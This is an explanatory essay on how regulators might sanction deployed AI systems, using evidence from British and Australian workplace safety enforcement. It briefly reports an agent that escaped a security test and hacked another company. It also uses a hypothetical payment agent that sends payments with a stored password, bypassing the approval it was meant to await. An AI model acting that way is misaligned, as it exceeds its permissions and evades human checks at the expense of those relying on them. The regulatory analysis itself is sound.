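# Choosing sanctions for deployed AI systems: evidence from workplace safety enforcement

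## The question, and the sanctions a regulator can choose from

A sanction is a measure that a public authority takes against a firm that has broken a rule or created a danger. When the problem involves an artificial intelligence (AI) system already in use, the authority can usually warn the firm, order a repair, impose a fine, suspend the system or withdraw it from the market. Authorities have only recently begun to choose among sanctions for AI, but workplace safety inspectors have made similar choices for decades, and researchers have measured some of the outcomes. The question is how far those findings can guide AI regulators.

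Safety law places obligations on a duty holder, the firm or person that must obey the rule. For AI the duty holder is usually the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, or the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Some of the hardest cases involve AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or making purchases, with little human input. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that the user sets an agent's goal while the agent determines the means, so its actions can surprise the firm that runs it. In July 2026 the developer OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, not a deployed product, had escaped from a confined security test and hacked another company, according to Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*.

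In a simpler, hypothetical case, a wholesaler runs an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and drafts payments for a clerk to approve. An inspector discovers that the agent has been using a stored password to send some payments without the clerk's approval. Nobody has lost money yet.

### What each measure does

A warning costs the wholesaler almost nothing. The agent keeps running, customers notice no change, and the people whose money is at risk depend on the firm's willingness to act.

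An improvement notice is an order to fix a breach by a set date while work continues. The firm has to pay for the repair, perhaps by removing the password and adding a check that blocks unapproved payments, but it can keep using the agent. The danger also continues until that date, so the notice is a poor fit for anything that could cause serious harm sooner.

A fine charges a firm for something that has already happened. The agent stays the same unless the firm decides that changing it is cheaper than paying again. Specialists call the effect on the fined firm specific deterrence, and the effect on other firms that hear of the penalty general deterrence.

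A suspension is a temporary halt to all or part of a system's use, and it ends when the firm has met stated conditions. The closest equivalent in workplace safety is the prohibition notice, which an inspector uses to stop an activity that risks serious injury, normally at once. A suspension protects people at risk immediately, provided somebody can switch the system off. But if the regulator halts the provider's product everywhere, and not just the wholesaler's use of it, every customer loses the tool, including those whose agents never accessed a password. Halting only the payment function would remove most of the danger with much less disruption, but the regulator has to understand the system well enough to identify which part to halt.

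Withdrawal means removing a system from the market with no set return date. The provider may never recover its development costs, and customers must find a replacement. The regulator also loses leverage, since a firm with no prospect of returning has little reason to fix the product.

Punishment is fairly rare among recorded AI incidents. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of such incidents, found fines, prosecutions, bans or other punitive consequences in 114 of them, or 10.75% of the total. AI companies led most of the removals and recalls, 97 cases in all, sometimes with a regulator involved. Tesla, for example, recalled about 50,000 vehicles and dropped an "Assertive" driving mode after regulators raised safety concerns. The percentage covers only recorded incidents, so it is weak evidence of how often misbehaving systems go unpunished overall.

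### How a fine deters

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economics essay that first appeared in 1968, treated law-breaking as an ordinary choice. People break a rule when they expect to do better that way than by any lawful use of their time and money. For a firm that cares only about money, and that looks only at average outcomes, the condition for obeying is short:

p × F > g

Here p is the probability that breaking the rule leads to a sanction, F is the size of the penalty and g is what the firm gains by breaking the rule.

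Suppose the wholesaler saves £100,000 by leaving out the check on payments, and the regulator catches and fines one such firm in twenty. A £1 million fine then costs the firm £50,000 on average, half of what it saved, so it leaves the check out. Obeying is cheaper only if the fine is above £2 million, more than twenty times the saving. Many people who saw only the one case would think such a fine wildly out of proportion.

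The 5% is the combined chance that an inspector finds the breach, proves it and decides to punish it. If inspectors found 10% of breaches and fined half of the firms responsible, a firm in breach would face only a 5% chance of a fine.

Adding a repair order barely reduces the necessary fine. If the regulator also requires any firm it catches to install the missing check, the firm keeps its £100,000 only in the 95% of cases where nobody catches it. The expected gain falls to £95,000, and the necessary fine falls to £1.9 million.

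More inspection has a much larger effect. Raising the chance of being caught from 5% to 10% halves the necessary fine to £1 million. A firm that considers only the average fine is deterred equally by a small chance of a huge fine and a larger chance of a moderate one, if the averages are the same. Becker drew the odd conclusion that, because inspectors cost money, the cheapest policy when offenders are indifferent to risk is to catch very few of them and punish those few enormously.

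That policy has practical limits. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict. A fine larger than everything the firm owns deters no more than a fine equal to it. Owners can also escape prosecution by closing the company and reopening it in another form. *Understanding effective enforcement tools in work health and safety* (Centre for Work Health and Safety, 2018) lists this practice, known as "phoenixing", among the problems facing regulators in Australia.

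Becker showed that offenders who like risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in its severity, while offenders who dislike risk respond more to severity. In American crime data from the 1960s, the chance of conviction usually seemed to have the larger effect. But those data covered felonies such as robbery and burglary, so they are weak evidence about companies.

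Becker's essay also considers who loses from a punishment. A fine moves money from the offender to the public, so society loses roughly nothing beyond the expense of collecting it. Most other punishments hurt bystanders as well. By the same logic, a suspension is a wasteful way to deter a firm, because its customers lose as well as the firm itself. A regulator interested only in deterrence would therefore choose the fine. The case for suspension is that it stops the harm, which a fine does not do.

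### Firms that do not do the sum

Many firms break rules without weighing the costs and benefits. Some do not know the rule exists, particularly when it is minor and unintuitive, such as a duty to keep documents for a set time. Others know the rule but cannot meet it. Small firms often lack the money and expertise to manage safety well, according to a research review by the Centre for Work Health and Safety, and a fine leaves them with even less money.

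Reed and colleagues describe an AI supply chain in which the developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the customers know the use but may never hear of the weaknesses. No one has all the relevant information. They also describe a perverse incentive against monitoring, because a firm that monitors its system closely produces evidence of its own breaches and can no longer claim it didn't know about them. If a regulator bases fines on what firms know, some firms will prefer to know less, and the simple formula doesn't account for this.

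Reputation and a sense of duty push in the other direction and lead firms to obey even when cheating would be more profitable. The main evidence comes from fieldwork by the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, which *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) uses throughout. Executives who had lived through corporate scandals valued their reputation for its own sake, even when the bad publicity did no great damage to profits. Managers of for-profit nursing homes made costly improvements in places where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, and when asked why, they answered that it was the law or that the inspector was right about the residents. People may flatter themselves in interviews, and Braithwaite accepted that some of this talk was humbug, but in some cases he could check it against what managers did or what residents told him.

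Fines can also matter less than the formula implies when they are small for the firm. Some large companies regard modest penalties as a cost of doing business. The Centre for Work Health and Safety cites a multinational that paid a £15 million safety fine in Britain, about 5% of its after-tax profit and less than 1% of its annual revenue. Its management still took notice and made changes, so in that case the fine's share of revenue was a poor guide to its effect.

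### The enforcement pyramid

If some firms calculate, some are confused and some want to do right, a regulator that treats them all alike will choose the wrong response to many of them. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed responsive regulation, in which the regulator's next step depends on how the firm responded to the last one. They drew it as a pyramid. At the base, where most of the work happens, the inspector persuades. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then shuts the plant or suspends its licence, and at the tip revokes the licence. When the firm starts to co-operate, the regulator comes back down. Graduated sanctions are sets of measures like this, with rules for where to start and when to move up or down.

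The underlying strategy is tit for tat, from game theory. The regulator co-operates first, retaliates when the firm cheats and forgives when the firm returns to compliance. Over many years, the firm gains no lasting advantage from cheating, and both sides still keep the savings from co-operation.

Ayres and Braithwaite start with persuasion mainly for practical reasons. Persuasion takes fewer resources than punishment, and a mining inspectorate that punishes first will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment also insults managers who were already trying to comply, and whole industries learn to resist it by exploiting loopholes. It makes inspectors less likely to learn about problems, too. Staff quietly told friendly inspectors where the problems were and which files to open, but told stern ones very little. Ayres and Braithwaite add that regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion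 where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, which fits AI fairly well.

A regulator needs the threat of severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid because some firms would exploit a regulator that only persuades. A firm will stall if it loses nothing by doing so, since delay postpones the cost of compliance and bargaining may reduce it. Rising penalties remove that advantage. The regulator also needs the moderate sanctions in the middle. If its only sanction is to take a television station off the air, it can hardly ever use it, and the broadcaster knows this. An authority that could only ban an AI product outright would have the same problem with the wholesaler's agent.

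Fines do not work on every firm, even in this scheme. Some nursing home owners resented the government so much that they let inspectors put them out of business rather than comply. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that for such firms the law needs measures that remove the ability to do harm, such as revoking a licence. They also concede that persuasion fails when a purely profit-minded firm expects to deal with the regulator only once. A large AI provider will deal with its regulator repeatedly, but a small deployer may not.

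### Starting from the danger

Under risk-based regulation, the regulator instead bases the strength of its first response on its estimate of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. An inspector who finds workers in an unsupported trench does not begin with advice, even if the builder is cooperative. Similarly, whatever the firm's attitude, the regulator might order repairs to the wholesaler's agent if it can move only a few hundred pounds, and halt it immediately if it can empty a client account.

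Many regulators combine the two approaches. Under Australia's national workplace safety policy, inspectors are meant to weigh the risk alongside the firm's record and attitude. The British data protection regulator normally increases its response as problems grow more frequent or severe, but in its policy, which Reed and colleagues quote, it reserves the right to use its strongest powers at once in serious or high-risk cases. The two approaches are also closer than they look, since Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, describes starting low as a presumption, which can be overridden. How much danger should override it is still in dispute.

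Danger is hard to estimate. The Centre for Work Health and Safety warns that regulators who rely on a narrow set of indicators, such as injury compensation claims, concentrate on familiar hazards and miss new ones. New kinds of AI agent have no accident record. In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2007) argue that no single factor, including a firm's attitude, is enough to guide regulators, who should also respond to how the firm operates, to their own institutions and to how different regulatory tools work together.

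### Do regulators climb the pyramid, and do firms respond?

The pyramid became popular with regulators long before anyone tested it properly. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked Australian businesses how they and an enforcement agency had reacted to each other during an investigation. They found little sign of tit for tat. Where it did happen, they found slight evidence that it improved firms' behaviour and none that it improved their attitudes. They also tested a gentler version of responsiveness, modelled on restorative justice, which tries to repair harm through dialogue. It was associated with better attitudes but not better behaviour.

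Other work by the same researchers gives the theory more support. Parker and Nielsen studied how businesses saw the ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator. Seeing the regulator as a threat had some influence on how firms managed compliance. Seeing it as both strong and fair was associated with improvements in behaviour and attitudes, though only a minority of businesses saw it as responsive. These are the firms' own perceptions, and a firm that already intends to comply may see its regulator as fairer for that reason.

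In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues gave business professionals hypothetical situations and found that fair treatment and respect for the law's authority mattered only to managers who had direct contact with regulators. If that holds for AI, fair treatment would be unlikely to influence a provider that deals with its regulator only through lawyers and online forms.

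The Centre for Work Health and Safety concluded that the pyramid's behavioural foundations are solid, but that there is limited evidence that it delivers the intended results in practice. One reason is that a fine works partly through the threat of prosecution behind it, so researchers struggle to attribute results to any single measure. Deterrence on its own is no better supported, since Braithwaite (2018) describes the evidence that it reduces crime as thin too.

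### Why look at workplaces

Workplace safety is a good place to look for firmer evidence. One regulator, such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive, oversees very many firms of every size. Hazards such as an unguarded saw or a badly stacked load come from the work itself, much as the wholesaler's problem comes from a tool that does a job the firm wants done. Inspectors can order a repair, stop the work, fine or prosecute, and they record which they chose. In New South Wales, the Centre for Work Health and Safety could use notices from 2007 to 2017 to see which firms offended again.

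Firms leave some injuries unreported, and diseases that take decades to develop barely appear in the records. Inspectors also tend to prosecute the most serious breaches, and a firm that has just had a fatal accident may behave differently afterwards whatever the inspector does. This creates a selection effect that makes any simple ranking of notices against fines misleading.

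## British improvement and prohibition notices

British inspectors deal with dangerous workplaces mainly through two written orders, the improvement notice and the prohibition notice. Parliament created them in sections 21 and 22 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) now serves several thousand a year. The individual inspector decides whether to serve one and doesn't need a court's prior approval or the firm's agreement. Local council inspectors enforce the same law in the workplaces allocated to them.

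### Ordering a repair

An inspector can serve an improvement notice on anyone who, in the inspector's opinion, is breaking health and safety law, or has broken it in circumstances that make a repeat likely. Under HSE's *Types of notice*, its guidance for staff, the inspector must state that opinion, name the legal provision, give reasons, require the firm to put the breach right and set a deadline. The deadline must be at least 21 days after the inspector serves the notice, because the firm has that long to appeal.

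The repair also needs an end point. An inspector can order a firm to fit a guard to a machine by 1 March, but can't order it to keep the guard in good condition for ever, because the firm could never finish. The inspector can instead order the firm to set up a maintenance system by that date. A regulator would face the same problem with AI products that change every few weeks, and could order a provider to set up a testing routine by a certain date.

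HSE's *Improvement and prohibition notices* advises inspectors to put only one requirement in each notice, explain in plain language what the firm did wrong, and let the firm choose a different fix if it is equally effective. A notice can fail in court if it misidentifies the failing. In Chilcott v Thermal Transfer, the court refused to uphold a notice in which the inspector said a firm had no written plan for the work. The firm did have a plan, and the real failing was that nobody made sure workers followed it.

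### Stopping the work

An inspector can issue a prohibition notice if they believe that an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. Nobody needs to have broken a rule, because the purpose is to prevent injury. An inspector who finds an unsafe scaffold can clear the site first and work out who breached what afterwards. If the inspector does think there is a breach, the notice must name it. The notice can go to whoever controls the activity, including an employee who is following orders and doesn't know the work is unsafe.

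Inspectors may delay a prohibition notice only if stopping immediately would be more dangerous than continuing, as with a chemical process that can't safely be interrupted halfway. Halting an AI agent in the middle of a batch of payments would raise a milder version of this problem. The risk doesn't have to be imminent, since Parliament has removed that word from the statutory section. Slow damage to health counts if each exposure adds to it.

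Prohibition notices can also cover more than machines and scaffolds. HSE issued its first prohibition notice against an occupational health provider after finding that untrained and unsupervised staff were carrying out workers' health checks, according to Bridges in *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks*. The danger from bad health checks is closer to what a faulty AI system might cause than the danger from an unguarded saw. In Railtrack v Smallwood, the court accepted that an inspector could prohibit train services on a route even though they had already stopped after a major accident. A firm that has voluntarily paused its product can therefore still receive an order not to restart it.

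Section 22 allows prohibition notices only for risks of personal injury. If the wholesaler's payment agent emptied a client account, an HSE inspector would have no ground to prohibit its use, because nobody would be hurt. An AI regulator that adopted a power like section 22 would need to decide which other harms should count.

Inspectors can use both notices in the same case. When poor maintenance has left a scaffold defective, for example, a prohibition notice stops people using it and an improvement notice requires better maintenance.

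Failing to comply with either notice is a crime and can lead to prosecution, according to HSE's *Enforcement Policy Statement* (2015). In November 2026 Wessex Water pleaded guilty to three charges over an explosion at a sewage works that killed four men in December 2020, including a charge of failing to comply with an improvement notice. The notice, described in the same run of press releases as HSE's *Fine for animal bedding manufacturer after worker loses fingers in machinery* (2026), gave the company seven weeks to show that it had properly assessed the site's fire and explosion risks. The plea came more than five years after that deadline, so criminal enforcement of a notice can be very slow.

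Government is a partial exception. Crown bodies receive notices with no legal force, and HSE cannot prosecute them for disobeying.

### Appeals, and the Chevron case

A firm can appeal against either notice to an employment tribunal, where HSE has to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the inspector served it properly. An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal hears the case or the firm withdraws, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal orders otherwise.

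A firm can delay a repair required by an improvement notice just by appealing, but a firm ordered to stop work by a prohibition notice must stay stopped unless it persuades the tribunal to suspend the order. This is a sensible way to allocate the risk of a mistake, because waiting does little harm if the inspector is wrong about a missing guard on a low-risk machine, but could kill someone if the inspector is right about a trench that is about to collapse.

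HSE admits that an improvement notice may not work on a short building job, because the job may end before the notice takes effect or before an appeal is decided. If the danger isn't serious enough for a prohibition notice, the inspector can only tell the firm to fix the problem and warn that a court may later treat continued breaches as an aggravating factor. The same problem would arise with an AI system that its provider replaces every couple of months.

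The leading case on appeals is HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Ltd, which the UK Supreme Court decided in February 2018. In 2013 inspectors visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea, concluded that corrosion had made the stairways and platforms to the helideck unsafe, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron appealed, and meanwhile removed the metalwork and had it tested. Nearly all of it passed the British Standard strength test, and the results indicated that nobody had been at risk of falling through.

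The courts had to decide whether the tribunal should have considered those results, which no inspector could have had on the day. In 2015 the English Court of Appeal had ruled, in another case, that a tribunal should consider only what the inspector knew or ought to have known. The Scottish courts disagreed in Chevron's case, and the Supreme Court unanimously sided with them. Lady Black, who gave the judgment, reasoned that a firm appeals against the notice, not the inspector's opinion. The tribunal therefore has to decide whether the risk existed when the inspector served the notice, and it can use any evidence on that point, whenever it emerged. Repairs the firm made afterwards are irrelevant because they don't show whether the place was dangerous before.

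This matters for orders that a regulator makes in a hurry. An inspector can act on rusty stairs without waiting for laboratory results, and cancelling the notice later doesn't mean the inspector was wrong to act. Cancellation also removes an official finding of danger that turned out to be false, although the firm can't recover the working time it lost.

A similar rule would suit cases where a regulator suspended an AI system because of a few alarming reports. It would also give the provider an advantage, because the provider would usually run the later tests on its own system and the regulator would have to respond to them. An agency without its own technical staff could easily lose an appeal even when it had been right.

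### How inspectors choose

Sections 21 and 22 give inspectors the power to act but do not specify when to use it. Inspectors decide that using HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* (2013), a seven-step procedure. In HSE's example, an inspector finds a lathe with a long metal bar spinning in the open, and the procedure works roughly as follows.

The inspector first lists the problems, with the serious ones at the top, then considers whether anyone could suffer serious personal injury, meaning death, permanent disability or an injury that needs immediate hospital treatment. Somebody could become entangled in the bar and die, so the inspector would normally prohibit use of the lathe at once. Once the immediate danger is gone, the inspector goes through the rest of the model to decide what else to do.

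The third step is to measure the "risk gap", the difference between the risk the inspector finds and the risk that would remain if the firm obeyed the law. The inspector describes each risk by the harm that could credibly happen and how likely it is. With the bare bar, serious injury is probable, but a proper guard would reduce the chance of touching the bar to nil. The inspector looks up both risks in a grid, using one grid where a few people are at risk and another where many are, to find whether the gap is extreme, substantial, moderate or nominal. The lathe's gap is extreme. Only the potential for harm counts at this stage, so an earlier injury on the lathe would not change the result.

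In the fourth step the inspector combines the gap with the authority of the standard that the firm missed. A "defined" standard is one in legislation or an approved code. An "established" one appears in published guidance or is common knowledge in the industry. An "interpretative" one is unpublished, and the inspector may have to work it out from first principles. The combination gives the initial enforcement expectation:

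| Risk gap | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Improvement notice, consider prosecution | Improvement notice, consider prosecution | Improvement notice |
| Substantial | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter |
| Moderate | Improvement notice | Letter | Letter |
| Nominal | Verbal warning | Verbal warning | Verbal warning |

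Regulations from 1998 specifically require firms to prevent access to a rotating stock bar, so the standard is defined. The inspector should therefore expect to serve an improvement notice, perhaps on the firm's system for checking guards, and to consider prosecution.

New hazards lead to lighter sanctions under this table. A substantial gap leads to an improvement notice if the firm ignored a well-known rule, but only to a letter if nobody had written the rule down. That is fair to firms, which can't obey rules they've never seen. Because many AI standards are recent or missing, applying the same table to AI would result in a lot of letters.

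In the fifth step, the inspector considers the firm's past accidents, past enforcement, inspection history and general site conditions, along with whether it was deliberately saving money, how much harm occurred and whether its management seems able and willing to comply. These factors usually confirm the starting point or move it by one level, for example from an improvement notice down to a letter, or up to a notice plus prosecution. If the lathe had been guarded, but badly, and the gap had been moderate under published industry guidance, the starting point would be a letter. With a poor record the firm could get a notice, and with a good one it might get only a verbal warning.

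A clean record would not help a firm much if its lathe had no guard. HSE tells inspectors that an extreme failure to meet a clear and well-known standard can justify prosecution whatever the firm's history. HSE's model reverses the enforcement pyramid, because the danger sets the starting point and the firm's behaviour adjusts it.

In the sixth step, the inspector considers strategic factors, which are whether the action serves the public interest and protects vulnerable people such as children and patients, whether the firm will stay compliant, and how other firms will react. One suggested test is whether the inspector could justify the decision at a public inquiry. These factors can qualify the decision but shouldn't determine it, and neither should public anger after an accident. The last step is to settle the action and its timescale, and inspectors and their managers can still overrule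 the model's result when they review it.

Some high-hazard industries need HSE's permission to operate. Inspectors measure the gap in the same way for these industries, but HSE can revoke the permission if the gap is extreme. Revocation is the closest equivalent to withdrawing a product from the market.

Since 2022, HSE's in-house lawyers, rather than its inspectors, have decided whether to prosecute, weighing the evidence and the public interest. In Scotland, the public prosecutor decides. HMCPSI, which inspects the Crown Prosecution Service, describes the change in *An inspection of legal casework in the Health and Safety Executive* (2025). It judged the lawyers' decisions to be strong but found some of the operational guidance out of date.

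### The latest figures

HSE issued over 4,800 notices and completed 265 prosecutions in its latest reporting year, and courts imposed more than £34 million in fines, according to Bridges' summary of HSE's annual report. Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), a law firm's note on HSE's July meeting, reports 250 prosecutions, an 88% conviction rate and £34.5 million in fines. The prosecution counts differ, but on either one HSE served roughly 18 or 19 notices for every prosecution.

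For earlier years, the table draws on HSE, the law firm DAC Beachcroft and *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year*, published by the charity British Safety Council.

| Year | Notices | Prosecutions | Conviction rate | Fines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | – | 361 | – | – | British Safety Council |
| 2021/22 | – | 290 | – | – | British Safety Council |
| 2022/23 | – | 216 | 94% | – | British Safety Council |
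| 2023/24 | about 7,000 | 248 | about 92% | – | DAC Beachcroft |
| 2024/25 | over 4,400 | 246 | 96% | over £33m | HSE; DAC Beachcroft |
| 2025/26 | over 4,800 | 250 or 265 | 88% | over £34m | Bridges; Gordons |

In 2024/25, inspectors issued about 3,200 improvement notices and 1,200 prohibition notices. They ordered a repair nearly three times as often as they stopped an activity.

The average fine per conviction in 2025/26 was about £150,000, but that is a poor guide to what a small firm pays. Four of the fines that HSE announced in November 2026 were for £16,000, £20,000, £20,000 and £80,000. If these are at all typical, a few very large penalties pull up the average. The £16,000 fine was for a case in which a trainee scaffolder fell five metres and died. The £80,000 fine went to a napkin manufacturer after a machine crushed a worker's hand. HSE had already taken action over guards on the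 company's other machines in 2010, 2014, 2019 and 2021, and inspectors are supposed to weigh this kind of record in the fifth step.

### Fee for Intervention

A firm can owe HSE money without going to court. Since 2012, under its Fee for Intervention scheme, HSE has charged firms for the time its inspectors spend on a "material breach", meaning one serious enough for the inspector to write to the firm about it. Notices and letters both count, but verbal warnings don't. The bill covers the hours spent finding the breach, helping the firm fix it and taking enforcement action. The firm doesn't need to have had an accident, according to BTO's *Health and Safety Executive's focus for 2026*, a law firm's briefing.

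The hourly rate was £174 in 2024/25, so twenty hours of work would have cost a firm £3,480. HSE's board had the 2026/27 rates on its agenda in January 2026 (HSE, 2026). In law the charge recovers costs and is not a penalty, but this makes little practical difference to the firm paying it. In Becker's formula, the charge is a very small sanction with a far higher probability than a fine, because every firm that an inspector finds in material breach should be billed.

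The scheme gives HSE a financial interest in finding breaches. It also makes the fee depend on whether an inspector gives a verbal warning or sends a letter, which is one of the finer judgements an inspector makes. Managers could become less willing to talk freely to an inspector who is charging by the hour. An AI regulator short of money would find such a fee tempting, but it would need to let firms dispute the bill before people independent of the regulator.

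### Too much discretion, too little enforcement?

Everything after the second step of the model depends on the words the inspector picks. There is no formula for choosing between "possible" and "probable", so two honest inspectors could choose different sanctions for the same machine. HSE concedes that likelihood can be a subjective assessment, that it varies within and between industries, and that inspectors can't simply derive it from accident rates.

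HSE says this is partly deliberate, because workplaces differ too much for a linear model to capture every case and it doesn't want the model to dictate decisions. Its policy statement defines consistency as a similar approach in similar circumstances, not uniformity. To keep inspectors consistent, HSE relies on peer review and on managers, who run a sample of past decisions through the model. Those checks are reasonable, but they only catch decisions that seem odd to a colleague. A better test would be to give several inspectors the same file and count how often they agree.

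Figures support the complaint that HSE enforces too little. Prosecutions fell by 40% between 2018/19 and 2022/23 (the British Safety Council put the fall at 67%, but its own figures give 40%). They have since recovered slightly but remain more than a quarter below the 2018/19 level. Notices fell by more than a third in 2024/25 alone. The criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte made a harsher version of this argument in *Regulatory Surrender* (2010), which treated the decline of inspection and prosecution as a retreat from enforcing the law.

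HSE's stated policy is that it is neither possible nor necessary to pursue every breach, and that inspectors should concentrate on the most serious risks. It also expects them to minimise the burden on business. It can cite 14,927 proactive inspections in 2025/26, against a target of 14,000 (HSE, 2026), and the partial recovery in notices. In the last quarter of that year, 97% of the firms it surveyed said the inspector had given practical advice that would improve safety.

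This evidence doesn't fully settle whether HSE is too lenient. Some firms' good opinion of their inspectors doesn't show that the prospect of inspection deters others. The favourable review of HSE's lawyers covered the cases that inspectors sent them, so it can't show whether inspectors send too few. The fall in notices doesn't prove that HSE has become more lenient, either. Nearly four in five inspections in 2025/26 covered health hazards such as dust, noise and asbestos, and a change in what inspectors look for could change how many notices they write. Deaths in work accidents fell from 128 in 2024/25 to 126 the next year, but two years of figures are far too few to show whether enforcement had any effect.

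## What firms do after a notice: a British survey and New South Wales records

HSE's annual totals count what inspectors did, but it is harder to find out what firms did next. Researchers have surveyed firms and searched enforcement records for those that faced enforcement again. The two methods are prone to different errors.

### Asking British firms

For years British researchers could say little about notices in particular. According to Fidderman's *Pick 'n' mix*, the consultants Greenstreet Berman reviewed the evidence for HSE but struggled to isolate the effect of formal enforcement because most studies combined it with inspection. Inspectors give advice as well as orders, so a firm that improves after a visit may have responded to the advice rather than the order. The consultants were also unsure why firms fear enforcement and how action against one company deters others.

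HSE's *Evaluation of EPS and enforcement action* addresses those questions more directly (EPS is the regulator's Enforcement Policy Statement). Researchers surveyed inspectors and duty holders, including firms that had been prosecuted or had received improvement or prohibition notices. They looked at whether and how enforcement changed the way firms managed safety, and how firms reacted to news of accidents or enforcement elsewhere. In a second phase they spoke to employers, inspectors and victims' representatives, and ran focus groups with workers, who are well placed to contradict a manager's account.

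The researchers surveyed firms that had received a notice, so they could separate the effect of the notice from that of the visit, but they had to rely on what managers told them. Because the regulator funded the questionnaire, a manager had good reason to mention a new machine guard and leave out that staff had since removed it. Firms that have closed, or that still resent the inspector, are probably the least likely to reply. Even an honest manager can't know whether the firm would have made the same repair after a friendly conversation.

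Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a poll of 1,700 respondents in HSE's fifth annual report on offences and penalties, 82% believed they ought to comply with safety rules to protect their reputation, while 45% said HSE's enforcement powers made them more likely to act on its advice. Personnel Today, which reported the poll, concluded that productivity and reputation, not fear of legislation, motivate companies.

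The figures don't fully support that conclusion. It is easy to agree that reputation matters, but in a 1999 evaluation of an HSE campaign, which Fidderman describes, only 2% of companies had made improvements because of their image. Later studies found firms more sensitive to publicity, but much of the gap between 2% and 82% probably comes from asking people what they believe instead of why they did something. The 45% is also a large share, since some of the other 55% would presumably have followed the advice anyway. FMLink's *UK's HSE survey identifies how to secure health and safety compliance* (2005), which seems to describe the same poll, lists enforcement among employers' main concerns, along with reputation and the cost of accidents.

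Researchers can avoid some of these problems by inspecting workplaces themselves. For HSE's *Making an impact on SME compliance behaviour*, a study of small hairdressing salons in six English local authorities, Fairman and Yapp interviewed each business, then carried out a full inspection and asked about the breaches they found. According to Safe Work Australia's literature review *The effectiveness of work health and safety interventions by regulators* (2013), the salons saw compliance as doing what the inspector told them. Many managers knew that their staff suffered from back pain or dermatitis but had not connected this with the work. They normally made the changes an inspector told them to make, without delay or argument, because they feared penalties or legal action from customers.

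So the orders worked, but perhaps only on the faults they named. A salon that waits for instructions will fix the fault in the notice and leave the one next to it. If the wholesaler behaved the same way, it would remove the stored password from its payment agent and never check whether its other software had one.

Larger firms seem to need less instruction from regulators. Safe Work Australia's review suggests that they are better at working out what a rule requires and worry more about their reputation. The review also cites Wright and colleagues (2005), who found that fear of disruption to the business was one of the main reasons firms complied. If that is right, a prohibition notice is effective partly because the firm loses working time, even though it pays the regulator nothing.

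Later reviews leave much of this unsettled. HSE's *What works in delivering improved health and safety outcomes*, which covers evidence published since 2002, identifies gaps that need further research. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), a review of 53 earlier reviews, concludes that many safety measures work, but that the studies often have weak methods and few show how a measure leads to safer work.

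### Counting repeat sanctions in New South Wales

Another approach is to look at firms' records instead of asking them what they did. Angelica Vårhammar did this in a study for the Centre for Work Health and Safety, using 2012 to 2017 data from SafeWork NSW, the workplace safety regulator in New South Wales. Vårhammar compared improvement and prohibition notices with three other sanctions: penalty notices, which are on-the-spot fines that need no court; prosecutions; and undertakings, which are firms' binding promises to put things right, accepted by the regulator in place of prosecution.

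The Centre used survival analysis, a method from medical research that estimates what share of a group has not yet experienced some event as time passes. Here the event was another sanction of any of the five kinds. Firms with no further sanction when the data end count as survivors for as long as the regulator's records cover them, and then drop out of the calculation.

The table shows how many days passed before a given share had received another sanction. A dash means the share never got that high.

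| Share sanctioned again | Prohibition notice | Improvement notice | Penalty notice | Undertaking | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7 | 6 | 97 | 327 |
| 30% | 7 | 69 | 43 | 468 | 1,171 |
| 40% | 40 | 167 | 112 | 586 | – |
| 50% | 156 | 425 | 504 | – | – |
| 70% | 1,407 | 1,592 | 1,532 | – | – |

Half of the firms given a prohibition notice had another sanction within 156 days, compared with 425 days for an improvement notice and 504 for a penalty notice. The share of firms with no further sanction stayed at or above 70% after a prosecution and 60% after an undertaking.

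The Centre suggests that less forceful tools, as SafeWork NSW currently uses them, carry a higher risk of reoffending. The ranking only partly fits that, because an order to stop work is more forceful than an order to repair something, yet it ranked last. There are good reasons not to take the table at face value, which would mean that an inspector who finds a deadly scaffold should not stop anyone using it.

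### Why prohibition notices came last

After a prohibition notice, one firm in ten received another sanction within a day, and three in ten received one within a week. A firm can hardly stop work, fix the problem, lapse and get caught again in a day. Much more likely, the inspector wrote several notices about the same site or came back about the same problem. The Centre could rarely tell which problem a sanction concerned, so its analysis counts both as reoffending. If an inspector had halted the wholesaler's payment agent on Monday and ordered the firm to remove the stored password on Tuesday, the analysis would have counted the wholesaler as reoffending within a day.

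Most of the gap between the two notices appears in those first weeks. About five months after a prohibition notice, half of the firms had not been sanctioned again, and half of those went more than four further years without another sanction. At the same point after an improvement notice, 60% of firms had not been sanctioned again, and half of those received another sanction in just under four years. So from the fifth month on, the firms that had to stop work did slightly better. This may be partly because the worst of them had already been sanctioned again and were no longer counted, but it is not what one would expect if a stop order left firms unreformed.

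Prohibition notices also go to a different mix of firms. Construction firms received 37% of them but only 23% of improvement notices. Many builders work on several sites at once, each with its own hazards, which gives inspectors more chances to find something wrong.

The outcome measure has a weakness. The records contain breaches that an inspector found and acted on, not injuries, so a firm that nobody visits has a clean record however dangerous it is. Australian regulators told the Centre that they check up on some or all matters after issuing a notice, so a notice probably makes a firm more likely to get caught for something else. If a stop order brings the inspector back sooner than a repair order does, the firm will look worse in the records even if it has become safer.

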